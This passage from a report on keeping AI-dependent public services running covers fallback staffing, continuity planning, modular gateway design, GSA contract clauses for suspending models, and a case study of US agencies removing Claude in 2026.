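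Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use the tool, and the patients may have differed. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period, which is lower than their unaided rate in the first and suggests that something else had also changed.

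There is less evidence from office work, but it is closer to the benefits office's problem. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes one real case, in which an accounting firm stopped using software for tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Its accountants then found they could no longer do the work properly themselves.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The experiment measured how well people learned something new over a short period, so its results apply more to new recruits than to experienced clerks. Colorado's adjudicators did just as well without AI, but they hadn't come to depend on it.

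Regular practice is the obvious remedy, though it reduces capacity. Suppose each of the 50 staff works without the model for one day in every 20. On an average day, 2.5 people close 12 claims each instead of 44, so the office closes 2,120 claims instead of 2,200. That uses up 40% of its spare capacity. Practice half-days would use 20%. The office can also compare the unaided decisions with the model's, which may reveal faults in the model. It should stop the practice days while clearing a backlog.

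Practice in working without the model matters most for staff who joined after it arrived. The office should also write down what experienced staff know, such as the private question banks that some of Colorado's adjudicators kept. Some Pentagon staff went back to spreadsheets when they lost Claude in 2026, which they could do only because they still knew how to work that way.

### Continuity planning

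A continuity plan sets out how an organisation will keep its essential work going when something it relies on fails. Under NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), an agency first writes a policy statement for its planning. It then carries out a business impact analysis to identify its essential processes, what they depend on, and the longest acceptable interruption to each, called its maximum tolerable downtime. The recovery time objective is the longest that a particular system, such as the model, can be unavailable before the effects become unacceptable.

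The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because an agency also needs time to process the work that piled up. The office with 2,000 claims a day can calculate how much shorter. A claim that arrives at the end of day 3 has 4,200 others ahead of it, which is seven days' work at 600 a day. If staff take claims in order, they reach it on day 10, just as the model returns. No claim waits longer than this one. As long as the restored service can at least keep up with new claims,

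longest extra wait = length of outage × (1 − claims closed per day without the model / claims received per day).

Here the longest extra wait is 10 × (1 − 600 / 2,000), or 7 days. If the office must decide urgent claims within 7 days and normally takes 3, they can wait an extra 4 days, so the recovery time objective is 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7 days. If staff decide urgent claims first, those claims have no extra wait, and the deadline for ordinary claims sets the limit. With 300 urgent claims a day, staff have time for only 300 of the 1,700 ordinary ones. If ordinary claims have a 30-day deadline and normally take 10 days, they can wait an extra 20 days, so the objective becomes 20 / (1 − 300 / 1,700), or about 24 days. Deciding urgent claims first therefore gives the office more than two extra weeks to replace the model safely, although the backlog would be very large by then.

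### What a drill should measure

NIST's guide distinguishes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure, from functional exercises, in which they carry out their emergency tasks in a simulated or real setting. It accepts a tabletop exercise for systems whose failure would do little harm, but recommends functional exercises for more important ones.

Discussing a plan can reveal that it names someone who has retired, but to find out how many claims a clerk will close without the model, the office has to withdraw it without warning staff. If managers announce the date, teams may put their best people on the rota and clear their backlogs beforehand.

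The office could begin with one team of ten for a single day. A coordinator should know about the drill in advance, keep claims with imminent deadlines out of it, and be able to restore the model at once if someone is at risk. The model should stay on for everyone else. The coordinator should record:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time until staff start working the other way | Whether they know the plan and where to find it |
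| Claims closed per person each hour | Whether the assumed rate of 12 a day is realistic |
| Errors found in a later check | Whether staff are keeping up their speed by cutting corners |
| Urgent claims identified and decided | Whether triage works without the model |
| Differences between individuals | Whether the fallback depends on two or three experienced people |
| Missing passwords, forms or records | What the office has to repair before a real outage |
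| Tools that stop working unexpectedly | Connections to the model that the inventory missed |

The check for errors needs more than one drill. If ten people each closed 12 claims, one drill would produce 120 decisions. If the error rate rose from 3% to 5%, the office would expect about six errors instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The office should combine results from several drills, with different teams and at different times of the year, before drawing conclusions about accuracy.

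A one-day drill also gives little evidence of how staff would cope in the second week, when they might be tired or might have got faster. The office can test its plan against both possibilities. Suppose staff close only 8 claims each in the drill, and the office estimates they would need a working week to get back to 12. In a real 10-day outage, they would close 400 claims a day in total for the first five days and 600 a day for the next five. The backlog would reach 15,000 and take 75 days to clear. If they never got faster, it would reach 16,000 and take 80 days.

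## Architecture and contracts that keep a model replaceable

Clerks can keep a benefits office running for a while without the model, but the backlog grows every day. How soon technicians can connect another model depends on how the office built the service and on its contracts with vendors.

### Following one claim through a modular design

In a modular design, technicians can exchange the model without rebuilding the rest of the service. Suppose a shop assistant quits after her employer halves her hours, then claims unemployment benefits. Her claim passes through six components:

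1. The application is the office's case system. It sends a request to "sort this claim" without naming a model.
2. The gateway looks up that job in a routing table, which lists a pinned version of Model A and names Model B as the standby. It adds the office's prompt for Model A and the passages of state law on reduced hours, then puts everything into the format that Model A's vendor expects.
3. The policy check confirms that the office hasn't suspended Model A and that the vendor may receive this kind of data. It also removes the claimant's name and Social Security number, which the model doesn't need.
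4. The model recommends the "pay" queue and cites the rule that a large cut in hours can justify quitting.
5. The output check, which is ordinary software, accepts the answer only if it names one of the three queues and cites a rule that exists. It sends anything else to a clerk.
6. The log records the model version, the full input, the answer and what the clerk did with it.

To withdraw Model A, the duty officer changes one entry in the routing table. The next claim goes to Model B with its own tested prompt, or to a clerk if Model B isn't ready. If Model B's vendor lacks approval to receive medical details, the policy check sends claims containing them to clerks. The application, the output check and the log do not change.

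The agent needs one more component, a tool service that holds the passwords. To write to an employer, the agent sends a request to the tool service, which checks the agent's permissions. The service then sends the letter from the office's account and records that stage as complete. If the officer suspends the agent, the tool service stops accepting the agent's requests, and clerks can find the open claims in the service's records.

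The gateway controls only the requests that pass through it, so the office should require its letter-writing contractor to use it too.

### What the office should keep for itself

The office should store these assets on systems it controls, in formats that other software can read:

- Prompts, with a tested version for each model the office might use.
- Test sets, meaning past claims with their correct outcomes and the rules for marking answers.
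- The documents behind the search index. Many indexes store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different embedding models produce different numbers, so changing the embedding model means rebuilding the index. At 50 passages a second, an index of 180,000 passages takes an hour.
- Fine-tuning data, so that the office can train another model on the same examples.
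- Logs, including the agent's completed steps.
- Permissions, meaning the list of what each agent may read, change or send.

The office should list the embedding model, which is easy to forget, in its inventory and keep a second index ready. If the office suspends every product from a vendor that also supplies the embeddings, the search stops working, and the substitute model has to sort claims without the relevant law.

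### The same claim on a vendor's agent platform

Now suppose the office had built its agent with the vendor's own tools. Staff typed the instructions into the vendor's website. The agent keeps notes on employers in the vendor's memory feature and reaches the case system through a connection the vendor manages. This version may well have taken less time to build.

The shop assistant's claim is missing her old work schedule, so the agent puts a hold on payment and writes to her employer. The office then closes its account with the vendor. When the employer replies, a clerk can see the hold but not the reason for it, because the only record of why the agent wrote is in the vendor's run history, which staff can no longer open. The office has also lost the agent's note that this employer files its payroll under a parent company's name.

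The vendor may let the office export the instructions and notes as text, but technicians would still have to rebuild the connections and work out which tasks the agent had left half finished. The open claims are the most urgent part of the problem, so an office that already relies on such a platform can start by copying the run history to its own database every few minutes.

### Government platforms that offer several models

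The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal is meant for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. An official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock".

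The portal's main advantage in a withdrawal is that staff could move to another product the same day, because all three are already cleared for sensitive unclassified data. But for almost nine months it offered only Gemini, so staff would have had no substitute on the portal if Gemini had been withdrawn. Officials had planned to add Claude as well, but the dispute with Anthropic stopped them.

GenAI.mil also includes features that belong to one vendor. Its version of ChatGPT offers projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up with their own instructions and files. Staff can use ChatGPT to automate repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. A unit that builds a custom GPT for travel forms can't run it on Gemini, so it should keep the instructions, files and a few completed forms outside ChatGPT. For ordinary chat, users can pick another model from the menu.

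GSA's USAi platform gives civilian agencies shared access to models from several companies. GSA's same-day suspension of Anthropic's models showed that one central team can stop a model for many agencies at once. A block on USAi doesn't affect models that agencies use under their own contracts. Central control also means that a mistaken suspension would interrupt all the agencies on the platform together.

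### Contract terms for leaving a vendor

Vendor lock-in means that leaving a vendor is too slow or expensive to be practical. In memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI, the White House budget office tells agencies to guard against lock-in, for example by requiring vendors to make data and models portable. GSA has turned that instruction into contract language, publishing a draft clause (552.239-7001) in March 2026 and a revised draft in June.

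Both drafts also dealt with politics. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which call for truthful and politically neutral answers. In December, the budget office followed up with guidance, M-26-04, that imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

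The March terms below come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares them with the June version.

| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where the model is incidental |
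| Naming the models in use | Within 30 days of award | By a date in the contract, or within 120 days of starting work |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before planned changes to the AI systems or their providers; 7 days after finding that a change weakened safety or accuracy | The same periods, plus immediate notice of emergency changes and details of any rollback |
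| Portability | Open formats for data, custom work and the AI systems themselves | Export of government data in standard formats, with tools for moving custom work |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, then daily updates | Within 72 hours of discovering an incident, then daily updates |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer fills in |
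| Notice and chance to cure | None | Contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice |

Some of the June changes would have made withdrawal harder. If the contract set no date, a contractor could have waited 120 days before telling the benefits office which model its letter-writing tool used, and a model could fail long before then. The exemption for common commercial products would also have covered some of the embedded models that inventories tend to miss.

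A notice that explains how to roll back is more useful in an emergency than one that only describes the fault. The contractor's chance to cure the fault didn't have to delay a shutdown, because it limited only when the contractor paid. The agency could still suspend the model at once and dispute the bill later.

In both drafts, contractors owed decommissioning costs only if the agency ended the contract because they had violated the unbiased AI principles. A contractor whose model contained a backdoor wouldn't have owed anything under that provision unless the fault also violated one of those principles. An agency that wanted the contractor to pay after a security failure would have needed a separate term.

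### Why industry objected

Many companies that sell AI services to the government don't make the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association for federal suppliers, said in its comments on the June draft (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026) that its members can't force a model developer to give them advance notice. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. In its earlier comments on the March draft (Coalition for Government Procurement, *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*), the association also said that a contractor might have to test the model continuously to notice a rise in bias.

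This objection is sound, because a contractor can't report what it has no way of knowing. But the benefits office still needs to find out, so if the contractor's duty is weaker, the office has to run its own test claims more often.

The Coalition for Government Procurement argued that a contractor could owe far more in decommissioning costs than it had earned, because agencies decide how deeply to build a model into their work. It also feared that officials would use a dispute about neutrality to leave a contract early and make the contractor pay for the move. Another reason to cap the contractor's liability is that, without a cap, an agency has less reason to keep its model easy to replace, because the contractor pays the extra cost of a difficult replacement.

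The positions on portability were closer than they looked. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement worried that contractors would have to reveal trade secrets in the schema (the description of how the data fits together) and provide unusual exports free of charge. An agency needs part of the schema, because staff can't use an exported claim with the status "3" unless they know what 3 means. But the Coalition's own proposal would have included whatever information makes the export usable. The remaining question is who pays, which the agency and contractor could settle by agreeing on a price for a full export before signing.

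The association also pointed out that the June draft borrowed its definition of "incident" from a cybersecurity law and had no category for failures specific to AI. The 72-hour report might therefore never be triggered by a model that sends honest claims to the fraud queue without any intrusion. The association wanted one harmonised reporting duty and a separate definition of AI incidents. That definition would help agencies as much as contractors.

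### The clause in force since October 2026

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own acquisition rules. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that officers may also add it to existing contracts, and that it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main programme of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November.

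The final version gives agencies the right to suspend a model "at any time" without first showing a performance problem. It caps a contractor's decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. If the office's order is worth $400,000 and removing the model costs $150,000, the contractor pays at most $100,000. The clause now covers AI features in document and productivity tools, which closes part of the gap in the June draft. It generally doesn't apply to AI tools that a contractor uses internally and never gives the government access to.

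A duty officer dealing with a misbehaving model at 1 a.m. needs the broad right to suspend it, but an administration could also use that right against a model whose answers it disliked. GSA removed most of the language on unbiased AI principles but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that people could read that phrase in very different ways. An agency can reduce the risk of misuse by recording the reason for every suspension, which the duty officer should do anyway.

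*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes contract terms for replacing a model. The contractor must first make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The terms also let the agency run its own automated tests on the service as its staff use it, which is a better check than testing the model separately. Zava notes that an evaluation period is of little use to a buyer with no tests to run.

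The deadlines are still slow for an emergency. A contractor has seven days to report a harmful change after identifying it. At 1,200 claims a day, the benefits office would sort 8,400 claims in that time. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor has five business days to tell the office about it. If the developer gives 60 days' notice, the office would have about 53 days left. If testing a replacement takes 40 days, the office would then have about 13 days in which it could still return to the old model.

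When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, fine-tuned weights, search indexes and all backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This rule protects claimants' privacy, but when a model is withdrawn, it could also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Before ending a contract over a suspected fault, the office should export its data, check that the export opens in another system and order the contractor in writing to keep the rest.

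State and local offices can copy these terms into their own contracts, though a small office may lack the bargaining power to get them all. It should prioritize the right to suspend the model and a usable export. It should also ask for a phone call within hours of any serious fault, which the federal clause doesn't guarantee, and settle whether it must keep paying while the model is off.

### What modularity costs

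A common interface can prevent an office from using what each model does best. The earlier tests of models and harnesses partly support this objection. An office that ran both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the OpenHands harness would lose 11 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra, and one that ran both in PI would lose 27 on Claude.

But the office can use a different harness for each model, provided that the prompts, task records and permissions stay outside both. It can also accept some lock-in where the benefit is large enough. Suppose a vendor's special feature saves $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, but would add 10 days to a withdrawal. At $150,000 a day, each withdrawal would cost an extra $1.5 million. The feature is worth using if the office expects to withdraw the model less often than about once every four years (1,500,000 / 365,000 = 4.1). For a tool that can stay off for weeks without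 much harm, the extra delay costs far less, so the office can use vendor features more freely.

The gateway creates another weakness, because if it fails, no request reaches any model. Suppose each model is available 99.5% of the time and the gateway 99.9%. If the two models fail independently, the availability of each arrangement is:

one model, no gateway: 99.5%, or 44 hours of downtime a year

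one model behind a gateway: 0.999 × 0.995 = 99.4%, or 53 hours

two models behind a gateway: 0.999 × (1 − 0.005²) = 99.9%, or 9 hours

A gateway with only one model behind it makes the service slightly less reliable. Adding a second model lets the gateway prevent most of the downtime, though the gain is smaller if both models run on the same cloud. The office can run two copies of the gateway on separate machines. It shouldn't give staff an emergency route around the gateway, because they could still reach a withdrawn model that way. If both copies fail, claims should go to clerks.

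An attacker who takes over the gateway could read every claim, steal the keys for every vendor and put a withdrawn model back into service. An office that can't maintain a gateway securely might do better to use one run by its state's IT department. The gateway should do as little as possible and use keys that expire within hours. A second person should have to approve any change to the routing table, except for suspending a model, which one officer must be able to do alone. The office should keep a copy of the log on a separate system where the gateway can add entries but can't alter existing ones.

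Adding vendors gives attackers more places to steal data. If each vendor has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes claims, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 2% with one vendor, about 4% with two (1 − 0.98²) and about 6% with three. The office can avoid most of the extra risk by removing names and other identifying details from the past claims it uses to test standby models. A standby vendor would then receive real claims only after a switch, unlike a live standby, which handles them all the time and so carries the full extra risk.

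An office that runs downloaded weights avoids depending on a vendor, but it takes on security work that a hosted vendor does for all its customers. The office can pay a specialist company to maintain the system. It would then depend somewhat on that company, but the office could replace the company and keep the model.

Federal contract rules have also been an obstacle. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft's possible exclusion of open-source AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' group, called it unworkable to pass the clause's duties down to developers of open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the companies that use them.

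Under the final clause, the rules on foreign control don't have to be passed down for fully open models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights, but this exemption doesn't cover models with only published weights. The clause passes its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, so an agency can use an open-weight model whose developer never sees its data and owes it no warning about faults. Someone at the agency, or at a company it pays, has to follow the developer's announcements and outside security research. If nobody can do that work, a hosted model with a tested substitute is the safer choice.

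## The removal of Claude from US agencies in 2026

US agencies had to stop using Claude because of a contract dispute, not because the model had misbehaved. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said a vendor shouldn't be able to restrict a critical military tool. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

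The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. The Pentagon argued that the uses Anthropic was worried about were already forbidden, CBS News reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

The removal is still a useful measure of how fast a government can withdraw a model. Agencies had to find Claude, disconnect it, get a replacement approved and rebuild whatever depended on it, as they would with a dangerous model. They didn't have to detect a fault or debate whether to act, so they spent almost all their time disabling Claude and restoring the service.

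### Hours at some agencies, months at the Pentagon

Trump's order told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but it also allowed six months for those using them "at various levels", according to MeriTalk. An agency could therefore comply by cutting access the same day or by taking until late August.

| Organisation | What it did | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended Anthropic's models on the shared USAi platform | Same day |
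| Department of Health and Human Services | Cut off access to Claude | Days |
| State Department | Moved its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Days |
| Ten defence start-ups | Stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it | About a week |
| Marine Corps | Said it would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System | 3 weeks |
| Pentagon, classified systems | Had moved about 90% of the work, by its own account | 28 weeks |

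The agencies that removed Claude quickly mostly had an easier job. USAi already offered other companies' models, so GSA could remove Claude and users could switch to one of those. A chatbot is also simpler to move to a new model than a set of automated tasks, because its users can reword a question when the new model misunderstands it.

The State Department accepted an older model, GPT-4.1, so that it could replace Claude quickly. That can be sensible for a few months, but GPT-4.1 is nearing retirement, so the department may soon have to switch again.

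The start-ups are in the portfolio of J2 Ventures, an investment firm. Its managing partner said that most of the firm's companies had large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A small company that depends on one customer has a strong reason to act before it receives a formal notice. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* quotes a Marine Corps statement from an interview on 20 March. That statement is weaker evidence of speed because it doesn't establish how much the Marines had been using Claude in Maven beforehand.

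### The only model on the classified networks

The Pentagon had nothing ready to replace Claude on its classified networks. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for those networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running there until shortly before the ban.

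In mid-February, while the Pentagon was still threatening to cut Anthropic off, an official admitted that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly. The official said that other companies were behind in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but the Pentagon still had to install and test them. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was pursuing several models at once. The department was still testing candidates from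 OpenAI, Google and xAI in early June, more than three months after the order, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The military kept using Claude. Two sources told CBS News that US forces had used it in strikes on Iran that began the weekend after Trump's order. Amodei, whose company was about to sue the government, said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations.

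Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the talks with Anthropic, later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the only available model might fall behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A second approved model would also have shortened the withdrawal. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June, now directs national security agencies to buy from several vendors.

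### Rebuilding what staff had built on Claude

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Most of the work involved the software and habits that had developed around the model.

The military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and target weapons. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to the version of the Reuters story in Air Force Times.

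Ordinary code that Claude Code wrote keeps running after the tool is removed, but developers have to retest the prompts with the new model. The same story describes developers frustrated that they would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described a more limited role for Claude on the classified networks. She said it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an independent agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. This would have made the classified deployment easier to replace than one in which agents act in other systems, but replacing it still took months.

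Kahn also expected staff to have trouble adjusting to the new model. They had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. This is the problem of negative flips again, and it affects experienced users most because they have the most to unlearn.

Retraining takes a lot of staff time because more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If each of them needed only two hours to learn a new model's weaknesses, the total would be 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. The real figure could be much lower, because some of them may never have used the parts of Maven that relied on Claude.

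### How long security approval took

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

Saunders's estimate was too long for much of this work. Twelve months from the designation in early March would have run until March 2027, but by 10 September Michael was saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved. The Pentagon may have hurried the reviews, or saved time by putting new models into platforms it had already approved, such as Palantir's. Reusing a platform's approval is safer, because a rushed review of a model might miss a fault.

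An agency planning for an emergency should expect that a new system could take 12 to 18 months, but it should not assume that every change of model will take that long. Even the Pentagon's faster changes would be far too slow for withdrawing a dangerous model.

### How the deadline moved

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out on 27 February, which would have ended on 27 August. A source told CBS News that the formal designation, which reached Anthropic the following week, contained no timetable for removing Claude. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo that gave the department 180 days, until 2 September. Davies signed an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

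Breaking Defense obtained the April memo, and its article *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* traces the order down to the Air Force Research Laboratory's contractors.

| Date | Step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 0 |
| 6 March | First department-wide memo | 7 |
| 2 April | Second memo restarts the 180 days | 34 |
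| 21 May | Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 9 July | Research laboratory notifies its contractors | 132 |
| 1 August | Contractors must report where they use Anthropic's products | 155 |
| 1 September | Contractors must have removed them | 186 |
| 29 September | Department-wide deadline | 214 |

The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue an order of less than a page, and the laboratory took another seven to write to its contractors. Some contractors had already heard through earlier notices, but any that first learned of the requirement from the July letter had 23 days to find every use and another 31 to remove it.

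If the Air Force and the laboratory had each taken a week after the first memo, the letter would have gone out on 20 March. With the same 54 days to comply, contractors would have finished by 13 May instead of 1 September. The department could have saved those 111 days without better technology, either by sending one notice to every contractor at once or by drafting the lower-level orders in advance with the product's name left blank.

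Maven took so long because it had to be rebuilt and approved, not because of this delay. Palantir knew about the ban from the start and could work on a replacement while the Air Force was drafting its order. The laboratory's contractors, however, were waiting for instructions. An agency that wants to speed up its own withdrawals has to find out which of these problems would delay each use, because sending instructions sooner won't help a team that has no approved substitute.

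### Staff who waited for a settlement

Some Pentagon staff deliberately moved slowly. They told Reuters Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were delaying the switch because they were still using Claude to create workflows. This added to the work someone would later have to redo.

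The chief information officer of one federal agency expected the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline, and so planned to slow the phase-out of Claude. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to one of Anthropic's competitors or keep it easy to switch back to Claude.

It made sense for the staff moving workflows off Claude to wait. Suppose moving a workflow takes 100 hours, and staff see a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline. Waiting then takes 60 hours on average, compared with 100 for moving now, because a settlement would make the move unnecessary. Staff who moved early and then returned to Claude would also have to spend time moving back. Saving the old version of a workflow makes returning quicker, but staff still have a reason to wait until someone blocks the model or sets an earlier deadline.

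The government's signals gave grounds for hope that Claude might stay. In early March, Amodei described productive talks about either keeping Claude or arranging a smooth transition, although Michael said publicly that the talks were dead. As late as 3 September, a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, noted that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. The appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), only four days before the deadline.

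Most people probably complied in the end. One official, who thought the change was wasteful, said staff were following the order because "no one wants to end their career over this". Staff would have less reason to stall if a model were dangerous and someone told them what was wrong with it. If the evidence were secret or disputed, those who liked the model might well behave as they did in 2026.

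### What contractors had to certify

Contractors received instructions that differed in scope as well as timing. Hegseth first said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defence contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude for civilian clients. But the Air Force laboratory's July letter asked contractors to find every use of Anthropic in their systems.

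A company working for several parts of the department could therefore face different questions and dates. The laboratory set its deadline four weeks early to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. It collected the reports through an online form and told contractors to ignore the letter if they had already replied to an earlier notice. A reviewer would have to check that the earlier replies covered the same products and systems before combining them with the new ones.

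A contractor also had to ask its own suppliers whether their software relied on Claude, which was harder than completing the form. Removing Claude could then disrupt internal work unrelated to the defence contract. Breaking Defense pointed out that a court might later require agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal, which gave companies another reason to do no more than they had to.

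One standard notice would have avoided much of this confusion. It should state whether the ban covers a contractor's internal tools, name the affected versions and suppliers, and set separate deadlines for reporting and removal. A contractor could then send the same signed answer to every part of the department.

### Exemptions for critical work

The Pentagon allowed exemptions for work that was critical to national security and had no viable alternative to Claude. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, also kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. The removal therefore never covered every use at once, even after the government formally declared Anthropic a risk.

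An exemption of this kind is reasonable in a contract dispute, because the model works as well as it did before and stopping an important operation would do harm without improving safety. But the same rule would be dangerous if the model were faulty, because it would keep the model running where a mistake could do the most damage. An office withdrawing an unsafe model should normally remove it from the most serious uses first, even if staff have to take over those cases.

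Like the budget office's waivers, such exemptions can reward poor preparation, so each one should have an end date and a plan for replacing the model by then.

### Competing accounts of the result

On 10 September, 195 days after the ban, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, including everything in Maven, which had moved "months ago". He said the rest was on track to finish by the end of the month.

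On 11 October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and people building applications in Maven could choose among them.

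Both men had an interest in describing the change as a success, because Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither gave a date for the end of Claude's use in Maven, so it remains uncertain. Michael's 90% could refer to systems, users or the amount of work, and the last 10% might have been the hardest to move.

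The claim of no operational impact conflicts with what staff told Reuters earlier in the phase-out. One official said people were doing some tasks by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel, including searches of large datasets that Claude used to handle. Another senior official said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, but added that they shouldn't have relied on a single tool. The accounts are compatible if Sankar meant only that no military operation failed or stopped, though the extra hours of manual work would still be a drawback of the withdrawal.

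Opinions of the replacements differ too. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. This and the earlier complaint about Grok could both be true, because the models may have improved in the meantime and people were using them for different jobs. But his account is one official's summary of other people's opinions, and it is little evidence of whether the new models make fewer mistakes. Comparing the models on the same past tasks would be more informative than either account.

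In September another official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This isn't a fair test of the models, because the government portal didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to email. But it suggests that restoring access to a model isn't enough to restore the service, because a replacement that only answers questions leaves undone much of the work that someone had relied on an agent to do.

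### Exposure and outage at the Pentagon

If Claude had become unsafe on the day of Trump's order, exposure time would have lasted until each agency disabled it. That would have been less than a day for USAi, several months for Maven (if Michael's account is right), and at least 195 days for the last of the classified work.

In the benefits office example, most of the exposure time was spent reaching a decision. At the Pentagon, no further decision was needed after the order, but disabling Claude took months. The department could have cut the connections much sooner, but it kept the model running while it prepared replacements. This kept the outage short for many users but made the exposure very long.

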